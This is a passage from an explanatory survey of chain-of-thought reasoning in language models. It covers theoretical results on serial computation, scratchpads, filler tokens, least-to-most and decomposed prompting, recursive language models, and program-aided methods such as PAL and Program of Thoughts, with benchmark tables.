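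To prove the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer whose output is an execution trace. For a finite automaton, the transformer writes one state per token. Attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward network applies the transition function to that symbol and the state just written. A Turing machine also has a tape, which serves as its memory. Copying out the whole tape at every step would take too long, so each token records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. To read the tape, the transformer works out the machine's current position from the recorded movements and looks up the latest symbol written there. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs in this area typically simulate machines in this way.

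The construction assumes an idealized transformer. It stores numbers with a precision that grows as $\log n$, spreads its attention evenly over the positions it selects, and uses a slightly generalized form of layer normalization, a standard component. Simulating a Turing machine also requires that no position can attend to itself. The proofs of the limits on what transformers can solve require only the assumption about precision.

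Feng and colleagues obtained similar results for problems closer to school mathematics, namely evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with whole numbers modulo a prime. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can answer all such problems directly. Yet a transformer of fixed size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, can write out correct solutions in ordinary notation. Modulo 11, for example, it would write (2 + 3) × (7 − 4) = 5 × (7 − 4) = 5 × 3 = 4. Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest.

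They proved a similar result for dynamic programming, a method that solves small subproblems in order and stores their answers for use in later ones. One example is edit distance, the lowest total weight of the character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. A transformer of fixed size can write out the stored answers one by one if each depends on a limited number of earlier answers and input tokens.

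### What the theorems leave out

A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their upper limits apply to anything a model could learn, but their constructions do not imply that a model will learn to use its steps well. Feng and colleagues add that their theory does not explain how a prompt gets a model to produce a chain. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without bound, so they do not show that a model with dozens of layers needs written steps for a GSM8K problem with four operations.

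Parity belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, because a circuit of fixed depth can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Some theoretical transformers can do this in one pass. In practice, as Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings unless they write steps. Changing any single bit changes the answer, and a network that computes such a function in one pass needs very finely tuned parameters. A chain of thought replaces this function with a series of easy ones.

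Feng and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a million problems for each of several tasks. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps learned to produce near-perfect solutions, while models of three to five layers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. The models that wrote out steps had seen worked steps for every training problem, which is much more help than a language model gets from ordinary text.

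Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) examines a synthetic task on which several procedures earn a high reward, some of them efficient and others using far more steps than necessary. A model's ability to represent a procedure therefore doesn't determine whether training will lead it to use that procedure.

### From program traces to prose

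Before chain-of-thought prompting had a name, researchers trained models to write execution traces. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that large models could often write a program but not predict its output. They suspected that one forward pass was too little computation, so they trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering.

For the sum 29 + 57, the scratchpad first records a 6 with a carry of 1, then 86 with a carry of 0. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums with up to eight digits and tested them on sums with nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily as the models got larger. For polynomials, the model wrote the value of each term before adding them up. For Python programs, it wrote each line in the order it runs, followed by the values of all variables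 after that line. In the pens program, it would write the line `left = pens - 317`, then record that `pens` is 1,104 and `left` is 787.

These are some of their results, as the percentage of problems solved:

| Task | How the model learned it | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Artificial Python programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11 | 26.5 |
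| Artificial Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20 | 41.5 |
| Python programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Python programs written by people | The same, plus 17,000 programs written by a model | 5.1 | 17.3 |

The 26.5% comes from a looser scoring rule, used because the model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name. The last two rows show that scratchpads did not help automatically. With few training examples, the model did worse with a scratchpad than without one. Adding traces of contest programs and millions of single-line examples to the training data raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%.

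Nye and colleagues also checked whether practice with a scratchpad improves direct answers. They trained models to add with a scratchpad, then trained the same models to give only the sum. This brought no significant benefit, so the steps helped only when they were in the text as the model answered.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe the scratchpad work as probably the closest work on program execution to their own, and chain-of-thought prompting as a generalization of such specialized steps to natural language. Program traces were not their only precedent, since their introduction also credits earlier work that trained models to write solutions in words, including that of Cobbe and colleagues. But the scratchpad came before the chain of thought, so the program-aided methods of late 2022 revived a connection with code that had existed from the start.

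A chain of thought resembles an execution trace, and the chain for the pens problem contains the same numbers as the program's variables. But a program is complete before it runs, and its trace follows mechanically, whereas a model writing prose chooses each operation as it goes and also carries it out. The theorems about automata and Turing machines cover only the mechanical part, carrying out the operations.

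### How many steps a task needs

If written steps supply serial computation, larger problems should require longer chains. Amiri and colleagues proved this for several tasks in an idealized transformer whose attention heads each read a single position. For parity, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the string's length. For the product of two $N$-digit numbers, it must grow at least in proportion to $N$, and about $N\log N$ steps are enough. The method taught in school takes about $N^2$ steps, so the shortest chain need not follow it.

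They also trained ordinary transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits, using chains that kept only every $k$-th running parity. The models succeeded for $k$ up to about 3, so a chain can skip some states but not many. The proofs cover the worst case in one idealized design, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on the length of chains are known.

He and colleagues tested a harder problem related to parity. The input is a sequence of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members, which can be pictured as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The task is to find the combined rotation. Keeping a running product solves it, just as keeping a running parity solves parity, except that the machine has 60 states instead of two. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, no fixed-depth computation can do better on long random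 sequences than guessing, which is right 1.67% of the time.

Small transformers trained to write the running product were perfectly accurate at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%. Without a chain, two-layer models failed at 16 elements and four-layer models at 64, where an eight-layer model still got 88.6% right. Adding layers raised the length at which models failed, as the serial-computation account predicts.

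The theory does not predict their finding that models stayed at chance when they wrote only some of the running products and succeeded only when they wrote the full chain. A four-layer model without a chain could track about 30 elements in one pass, so combining two elements per written step was well within its capacity. Training probably failed to find a solution that the model could have represented.

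The same pattern appears in large models. When the rotations were described in words, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. When filler replaced the chain of thought, neither it nor smaller models in its family exceeded 3%. A model this size has enough layers for four rotations, so its low score without a chain reflects what it had learned to do in one pass.

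### Dots in place of steps

Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots, an example of filler tokens, did not help, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a task where dots do help. In 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to 0 modulo 10 in every place. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because the digits in each column sum to 10.

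Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it reached 100% accuracy when dots stood between the question and the answer, and 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately. The dots work because pairs of strings can be added independently, so the hidden state at each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and later layers can check all the sums together.

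This fits the serial account, since dots add room for parallel work but no depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit for transformers without steps still applies when a polynomial number of dots is added. Amiri and colleagues proved that, to compute parity, their idealized transformer would need a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial, but only one token per bit if it writes out the running parities.

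Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. The successful ones trained on a mixture of dot sequences and written chains that listed the pair sums. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered immediately. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the skill either, and most chains in ordinary text have that form.

Large models now benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) put five exemplars containing filler before each question. On a task that involves adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task that takes two steps to find a letter's position, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question did not help. Lanham and colleagues found no such gain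 in 2023, so their result no longer holds for all models. The gains are small compared with those from real chains of thought on arithmetic, but they show that some useful computation leaves no sign in the text.

### Steps between facts that rarely meet

Serial computation may not be the only benefit of written steps. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trace another to the way training data is organized. Text about France names its capital, and text about Paris describes its climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can combine two associations that it learned well. In terms of probability, if $B$ carries all the influence of $A$ on $C$, then

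$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

The researchers tested the idea on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, each either 0 or 1. They trained a ten-layer transformer on a million samples from one such world. In the main condition, each sample showed only a few variables that were close together in the network of influences. They never showed certain pairs of variables together in training, then had the model predict one variable in a pair from the other.

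The model's estimates for these pairs were much more accurate when it wrote out other variables first than when it estimated directly. Writing out irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage also largely disappeared when each sample showed nearly all the variables, or when the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other. For pairs that had appeared together in local samples, direct prediction was already almost perfect.

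Locality also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on local samples and allowed to write steps matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly complete samples, which included the tested pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well when answering directly.

The experiment supports only part of the argument about language models, because its worlds had no abstract concepts and its prompts had no worked examples. It does suggest one reason why Sprague and colleagues found almost no gain on commonsense questions. If a question and its answer often appear together in the training text, the model can connect them directly.

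## How does least-to-most prompting break a problem down, and what makes it program-like?

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for problems longer than the worked examples in the prompt, where chain-of-thought prompting often fails. They took the name from educational psychology, where it means a progressive sequence of prompts that helps a student learn a new skill. The method uses two kinds of prompt and needs no training.

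### The two stages

In the first stage, the model splits the problem into subproblems, following exemplars in the prompt that show how to do this. In the second stage, a script sends the model one request per subproblem. Each request contains a fixed set of exemplars that show how to solve subproblems, then the subproblems answered so far with their answers, and finally the next subproblem. The original problem is the last subproblem, so the last response is the final answer.

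The SCAN command "jump around left twice" builds on "jump left", which means turn left and then jump. "Around" means doing this four times, which brings the agent full circle, and "twice" means doing the whole circle two times. For the first stage, Zhou and colleagues wrote eight exemplars, one of which splits "jump around right" into "jump right" and "jump around right". Following this pattern, the model lists "jump left", "jump around left" and "jump around left twice".

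The second stage then takes three requests:

| Subproblem | Earlier answers in the prompt | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "jump left" | none | `"TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP"` |
| "jump around left" | "jump left" | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4` |
| "jump around left twice" | "jump left", "jump around left" | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 2` |

Written out, the last expression is a left turn and a jump, eight times over, or 16 actions.

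The second-stage prompt has 14 exemplars, but none resembles the whole command, because none combines "around" with "twice" or "thrice". Decomposition splits the command into three subproblems that are each close to an exemplar. "Jump left" is itself an exemplar, "jump around left" differs from the exemplar "walk around left" by one word, and the exemplar "jump right thrice" shows how to repeat a finished expression.

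### Python notation on SCAN

The answers in the table are Python expressions. Zhou and colleagues used this notation because a full list of actions can be long and the models of the time usually accepted only about 2,000 tokens. After the model answered, a short script expanded each expression into the list of actions that SCAN requires.

A program outside the model therefore did the repetition. To find out how much this mattered, Zhou and colleagues gave the model six examples of expanding such expressions and tested it on 1,000 of them. The model expanded 99.7% correctly, so the whole method would have stayed above 99% accuracy without the script. The baselines also used the notation and the script, so the script cannot explain the gap between the methods.

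These are the results on SCAN's length split, as the percentage of commands translated correctly:

| Model | Least-to-most prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Standard prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | 76.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| code-davinci-001 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The chain-of-thought prompt used the same 14 exemplars as the second stage of least-to-most prompting, but the model had to translate the whole command in one response. In "walk and walk around left thrice", for example, code-davinci-002 translated "walk around left thrice" as `("TURN_LEFT" + "WALK") * 4`, which accounts for "around" but omits "thrice". Least-to-most prompting handles "around" and "thrice" in separate steps, and with it code-davinci-002 made only 13 errors on the test set. In six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in seven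 it treated "after" as "and", which puts the two halves of the command in the wrong order.

The 99.7% figure is reported with 14 exemplars, but the decomposition prompt adds eight more, and these do show "around" together with "thrice". Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, so the prompt comes close to stating the rules that Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks had to infer from thousands of examples. The result shows that a model can apply a known set of rules at greater length, which chain-of-thought prompting did not achieve with the same rules.

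### What the comparison between the two models can show

Chance does not explain the 24-point gap between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-002's score comes from 100 commands and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Zhou and colleagues also sorted 20 of text-davinci-002's failures by type. Only one was a faulty decomposition, while 15 involved "twice" or "thrice" after "around". For "look around left thrice", for example, the model had the correct expression for one circle, with `* 4`, but then wrote `* 3` instead of `* 4 * 3`. In most of these failures, then, it split the command correctly but made a mistake when modifying a Python expression, and a model with more practice at code might well do better at that step.

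The comparison cannot show that code in the training data caused the gap. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so both models had learned from the same code and differed only in the later training. OpenAI had also trained code-davinci-001 on code, yet it scored below text-davinci-002. Settling the later debate over code-trained models required more closely matched pairs.

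### Longer lists and longer word problems

The last-letter task isolates the effect of length better, because the rule stays the same and only the list grows. Joining the last letters of "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". Zhou and colleagues' decomposition stage splits a list into growing sublists, such as "think, machine" followed by "think, machine, learning". In the second stage, one exemplar joins the last letters of two words. The other starts from "ke", the answer to the shorter list, and adds "g".

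With two exemplars each, code-davinci-002 got these percentages of 500 lists right:

| Words in the list | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 84.2 | 50.2 | 31.8 |
| Least-to-most prompting | 94.0 | 83.0 | 74.0 |

Longer prompts do not close the gap. With eight exemplars and more than four times as many tokens in the prompt, chain-of-thought prompting reached 38.4% accuracy on 12 words. In the chains Zhou and colleagues print, the model usually finds every last letter correctly but then joins them incorrectly. In one, it had "n", "e", "s" and "n" and wrote "ness". Least-to-most prompting replaces one long join with a series of joins that each add a single letter.

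Those small joins still fail sometimes. A list of 12 words takes 11 requests, so a 74% success rate on the whole list means about 97% per request, compared with about 98% per request for a list of 4 words. Errors therefore build up at a nearly constant rate, as in any long calculation whose steps depend on one another. Splitting the problem lowers that rate but doesn't eliminate it.

On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into one prompt with a single two-step example, which listed two subquestions and then answered them. The chain-of-thought prompt was the same without the list, so the comparison measures what the list adds. The list raised accuracy only slightly overall, from 60.87% to 62.39%. It helped more on problems of five or more steps, raising accuracy from 39.07% to 45.23%, but lowered it by 2 points on two-step problems.

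The gain disappeared when Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts for both methods, using several exemplars from GSM8K's training data. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 68.61% of the problems and least-to-most prompting 68.01%. Most test problems needed no more steps than the new exemplars did, so least-to-most prompting had little opportunity to generalize to longer problems. All of these scores come from a 2022 model.

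The effect was larger on DROP, which asks questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic. On passages about American football, least-to-most prompting scored 73.42%. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 59.56%, lower than standard prompting. On other passages, least-to-most prompting scored 82.45% and chain-of-thought prompting 74.77%. Zhou and colleagues suggest the effect was larger because most DROP questions are trivial to split. For example, to find how many more Chinese than European nationals live in a city, a model needs to find the two numbers and subtract.

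### The parallel with a program

The three requests for "jump around left twice" correspond line by line to a Python program:

```python
jump_left = ["TURN_LEFT"] + ["JUMP"]
jump_around_left = jump_left * 4
jump_around_left_twice = jump_around_left * 2
```

Each subproblem corresponds to a subroutine, a piece of a program that does one job and returns a result. The appended answers correspond to variables, which store results under a name for later lines to use. The order of the list corresponds to control flow, the rules that decide which line runs next. Here the steps run from top to bottom with no branches. For the last-letter task, the decomposition stage in effect unrolls a loop, with one request for each iteration and the letters collected so far as the running value.

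The script sends the subproblems in the order listed, but nothing checks that the list is complete or that each one comes after those it depends on. A Python program, by contrast, halts with an error if it uses a variable that no earlier line has set. When code-davinci-001 split "run around left twice", it left out "run around left", carried on, and produced two repetitions instead of the correct eight. In another command it skipped the same kind of step and still got that part right, which an interpreter could not do.

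Least-to-most prompting doesn't enforce types either. A program can restrict a variable to valid actions, but while translating "look around left twice", text-davinci-002 used `LOOK_LEFT`, which is not a SCAN action, and carried it into the next steps. The model can also make mistakes when it reuses a stored answer, because it has to copy the value out again, whereas a program reads the same value from a variable each time. Code-davinci-001 dropped a pair of parentheses while copying one expression, which changed its meaning, and code-davinci-002 once worked out "dkgr" correctly but then gave "dkg" as its answer.

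### Subtasks as function calls

The second stage of least-to-most prompting uses one prompt for every subproblem. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, gave each kind of subtask a prompt of its own and had the model call these prompts by name, like functions in a software library. One prompt, the decomposer, writes what they call a prompting program:

$$P=\big((f_1,Q_1,A_1),\dots,(f_k,Q_k,A_k)\big)$$

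Here $f_i$ is the function for step $i$, $Q_i$ is the question sent to it, $A_i$ is the answer that comes back, and $A_k$ is the final answer. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan" with a space, the program has three steps:

1. `split` takes the name and returns "Jack" and "Ryan".
2. `str_pos` returns the first letter of each item in answer #1, with `foreach` to repeat the question for every item: "J" and "R".
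3. `merge` joins answer #2 with a space: "J R".

A controller, which is ordinary software, reads each step, sends the question to the right function and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt, so the model can use it when writing the next step. In least-to-most prompting, the model has to list every subproblem before solving any, and then find the relevant earlier answers itself. In decomposed prompting, a reference such as #1 fetches the answer. A function doesn't have to be a model. Khot and colleagues used a search engine as one of the functions for questions that need facts from several documents.

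Functions can call other functions. Text-davinci-002 was poor at finding the third letter of a word, for example, so Khot and colleagues split that subtask into numbering the letters and then picking the one at the right number. On lists of four and five names, longer than the three-name lists in the exemplars, accuracy stayed close to 100% with decomposed prompting but fell with the chain-of-thought prompts. Khot and colleagues also tested a "rolled out" chain of thought that spelled out the same procedure in one piece of text. It too did worse than decomposed prompting, so the procedure alone does not explain the gain. Separate prompts leave room for more exemplars of each subtask, which probably explains part of it.

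A function may even call itself. To reverse a list, the decomposer cuts it in half, reverses each half and joins the halves in the opposite order, until the pieces are short enough for an ordinary chain of thought. As a Python program, this is:

```python
def reverse(items):
    if len(items) <= 3:
        return ask_model(items)
    half = len(items) // 2
    return reverse(items[half:]) + reverse(items[:half])
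```

Khot and colleagues tried this on an older and weaker GPT-3 model, with exemplars of three to five items and test lists of up to ten items. Plain chain of thought did not carry over to longer lists at all. The rolled-out version also failed, because the text became too long and convoluted. The recursive version did much better on the longer lists.

One of Khot and colleagues' largest gains came from reading answers more reliably, not from better reasoning. Their only change was to add a second prompt that extracted the answer from the finished chain, and it raised the score from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. The usual approach is to search the chain for the words "answer is", which misses the answer in correct chains that end with a sentence like "he will need 8 packs of gum".

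### Programs that call the model

In decomposed prompting, the program is a list of steps in a small invented notation. A later approach lets the model write real code that calls a model. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), an early example, uses a REPL, an interactive session that runs each line of code as it arrives and shows the result. Any session can open another for a subtask, pass it arguments and receive an answer.

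Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, applied the idea to inputs that are too long for a model to read. Their system stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only a description of it, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code, Python runs it, and the model sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer, either as text or as a variable. One function in the session, `llm_query`, sends text to a language model and returns the reply, so the code can call a model inside a loop. To count the questions about places in a long list, the model might write:

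```python
count = 0
for question in context.splitlines():
    reply = llm_query("Is this about a place? Answer yes or no. " + question)
    if reply == "yes":
        count += 1
```

Python now enforces the order, and `count` is a real variable that the model cannot miscopy. The types are still not strictly enforced, so a reply of "Yes." would not be counted because of its capital letter and full stop.

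Zhang and colleagues varied the recursion depth. At depth 0 the code cannot call a model, at depth 1 it can call an ordinary one, and beyond that the called model gets a Python session too. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini to answer the calls:

| Method | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
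|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions only because they exceed its 272,000-token limit. The two OOLONG tests fit within that limit, so they are better evidence about decomposition. In OOLONG the model has to classify almost every line of the input and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to do this for pairs of lines. Code without model calls made GPT-5 worse on OOLONG, because a program can search for keywords but can't judge what a line means, which the model calls could do. On OOLONG-Pairs, however, code alone produced most of the gain, and the calls added to it. OOLONG has only 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so differences of a point or two between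 depths aren't meaningful.

Deeper recursion lowered the OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder made far more often than GPT-5 and which spread to the sub-calls when those also wrote code. They also had to warn Qwen3-Coder in its prompt against making too many calls, because without the warning it made thousands for basic tasks.

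### What each step can see

Least-to-most prompting keeps every earlier answer in the prompt, like a global variable that any part of a program can read. A function in a well-written program can read only what its caller passes to it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this difference affects what a model learns. Its "recursive models" don't use Python. When the model reaches a subproblem, it starts a new, empty context, and only the answer returns to the context above.

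In the notation of Yang and colleagues, $x_t$ is all the text so far, $\Pi$ selects the part that the model may read, and $g$ predicts the next token, which is then added to the text:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t\,\|\,g(\Pi(x_t))$$

$\Pi$ leaves the text unchanged in an ordinary chain of thought, but in a recursive model it returns only the current subproblem and the work on it. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) with arithmetic modulo 10, the model doubles 2 to get 4 in one context, squares 4 to get 6 in another, and adds 1 to get 7. The context that does the addition contains the 6 but none of the work that led to it.

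A transformer that reads the full chain can provably imitate a recursive model with a constant number of extra layers, so hiding text does not make new problems solvable. On test problems like those in training, the recursive models needed fewer examples, but the full-chain models caught up with enough data. On traces only modestly longer than the training ones, the full-chain models' accuracy collapsed while the recursive models stayed accurate, because a full chain lets a model learn shortcuts. If the result of an inner subproblem always equals the final answer in training, the model can learn to copy that result, which fails on problems where the two differ. A recursive model cannot learn this shortcut because its context leaves out the inner work.

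This concerns models trained on such traces, so it does not directly explain results from prompting. But it fits Khot and colleagues' finding that a rolled-out chain of thought did worse than the same procedure split across separate prompts. Yang and colleagues note that many current systems already give subtasks isolated contexts.

### A decomposition for each domain

Least-to-most prompting is limited mainly because someone has to write the decomposition prompt, and a prompt for one kind of problem rarely works for another. Zhou and colleagues found that exemplars that split math problems do not teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. Decomposition can also be hard within a single domain. When they gave code-davinci-002 handwritten decompositions of the GSM8K problems it had failed, it could solve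 almost all of them. The method does best on SCAN and last letters because the split there is mechanical, while on harder problems finding the split is most of the difficulty.

Decomposed prompting has the same limit, although a function such as `split` can serve several tasks. Recursive language models get further with one general prompt. On OOLONG, GPT-5 did much better when its prompt included examples of whole sessions, even ones unrelated to the task. But Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of interdependent parts:

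| Method | All problems | Math | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints on how to split the problems | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without the hints, the recursive system was far better than the plain model at logic and chess and far worse at math and computer science. With the hints, it beat the plain model in every area, so the problem was again the lack of a suitable decomposition.

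Training may make up for some of what the prompts lack. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 recorded sessions of a larger model working on tasks unrelated to the tests. Its scores as a recursive model on the four long-input tests rose by a median of 28% in relative terms.

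## How does a model reason by writing a program for a computer to run?

Recursive language models write code mainly to divide up a long input. The first methods that had a model write a program used the program more simply, to work out the answer to one question. Two of them, PAL (program-aided language models) from Gao and colleagues and Program of Thoughts from Chen and colleagues, appeared almost together in late 2022. Both relied mainly on the Codex model code-davinci-002 and used prompts without fine-tuning.

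### How PAL works

To build a PAL prompt, Gao and colleagues took exemplars that earlier researchers had written for chain-of-thought prompting and rewrote each solution as Python. In one of them, Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, and the question is how much money she has left. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```python
dollars_at_start = 23
number_bought = 5
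price_each = 3
total_price = number_bought * price_each
dollars_left = dollars_at_start - total_price
```

The prompt contains this program but not the answer, 8. The new question comes after the exemplars, and the model continues the text by writing a program to answer it. A script then runs the program in a Python interpreter, and the result is the answer. The program runs once, after the model has finished writing, so the model never receives the result.

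A program can also contain prose, because Python ignores any text after a `#`. In one exemplar, the question is what the date will be a week from today if 2015 begins in 36 hours. The solution includes a comment that today is 36 hours before the new year, followed by a line of code that subtracts 36 hours from 1 January 2015. On math word problems, Gao and colleagues found that comments did not help when the variables had meaningful names.

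Python runs a program the same way whatever its variables are called, but descriptive names improve the model's accuracy. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names with single letters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain-of-thought prompting. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. Breaking the calculation into lines mattered even more, as the model solved only 47.8% of the problems when the exemplars wrote each program as a single expression.

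The model still does part of the reasoning itself. The question in one exemplar is how many vegetables there are among a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges. Its program stores each vegetable with its quantity and adds them up. To write a program like this, the model has to identify which items are vegetables. Python then does the addition.

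### What PAL gained

These are some of Gao and colleagues' results with code-davinci-002, as the percentage of problems solved:

| Test | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K with larger numbers | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Colors and positions of objects in a row | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Dates | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting objects of one kind | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

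On ordinary GSM8K problems, PAL beat chain-of-thought prompting by only 6.4 percentage points. About half the numbers in these problems are integers from 0 to 8, which a model can usually handle without help. For the second test, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a much larger one, typically of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell by about 42 points with chain-of-thought prompting and about 11 with PAL.

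The larger numbers mostly disrupted the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of chains for the original and altered questions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16. For an item marked $140 with a 5% discount, the model took 95% of the price and correctly got $133. When the price was about $3.92 million, it again took 95%, but its result was about $5,000 too high.

This test has two weaknesses. Gao and colleagues produced most of the answer key by taking PAL programs that had solved the original questions and rerunning them with the new numbers, which could bias the test toward PAL. They checked 25 of those programs by hand and found them all correct, so any bias is probably small. Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, 9,318,738 of them red, and asks how many are yellow.

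PAL also works with least-to-most prompting. Gao and colleagues had the model split each problem into subquestions in prose, then answer them in Python. Each subquestion became a comment with code below it, and later code could read earlier answers from variables. On 500 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 72.8%, and on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, from 75.2% to 78.2%. PAL without decomposition scored almost the same on the full GSM8K test, 72.0%, which suggests that splitting GSM8K problems adds little once Python does the arithmetic.

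### How Program of Thoughts differs

Program of Thoughts also prompts the model with exemplars that contain programs, and a Python interpreter runs the new program the model writes. Chen and colleagues added several features, including the use of SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The model can write down an equation with an unknown interest rate and have the library solve it, whereas a chain of thought would have to solve it in text.

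They also made a zero-shot version, which told the model to write a program but gave it no examples. The model tended to write its reasoning in comments instead of code, so they slightly lowered the probability of the `#` token. With Codex, this version solved 57.0% of GSM8K problems. "Let's think step by step" solved 40.5%, but with GPT-3, so part of the gap may be due to the difference in models.

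A third feature is that the model can follow a program with reasoning in prose. In one algebra question, the program finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the question asks for a time of day. Chen and colleagues return the result to the model, which then adds 2 hours and 3 minutes to 11 a.m. They needed this second step only for AQuA, where the model must choose among options.

PAL and Program of Thoughts scored about the same on GSM8K, 72.0% and 71.6%, but on SVAMP Program of Thoughts scored 85.2% and PAL 79.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method, Program of Thoughts, is generally better, but the two papers also used different examples in their prompts. For PAL, Gao and colleagues reused earlier researchers' examples so that any gain would come from the method. Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 examples for each test and kept the four to eight that worked best on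 separate validation questions. Both 2022 papers gave the same model the same kind of task, so careful choice of examples could account for the 6-point difference on SVAMP.

Chen and colleagues got their largest gains on questions about companies' financial reports, which mix text with tables:

| Test | Chain-of-thought prompting | Program of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| ConvFinQA (questions in a conversation) | 45.6 | 64.6 |
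| TATQA | 61.4 | 69.0 |

They attribute the gains on the first two mainly to large numbers, often in the millions. The gap on FinQA was 24 points even though they accepted chain-of-thought answers that were off by up to 0.1%. It was smaller with GPT-4, a stronger model, which solved 58.2% of FinQA with chains of thought and 74.0% with programs.

Programs helped less on problems where calculation was not the hard part. Chen and colleagues sorted the AQuA questions by type and found the largest gains on equations, repeated calculations, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics. On geometry, probability and plain arithmetic, the two methods performed about equally.

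### Letting several programs vote

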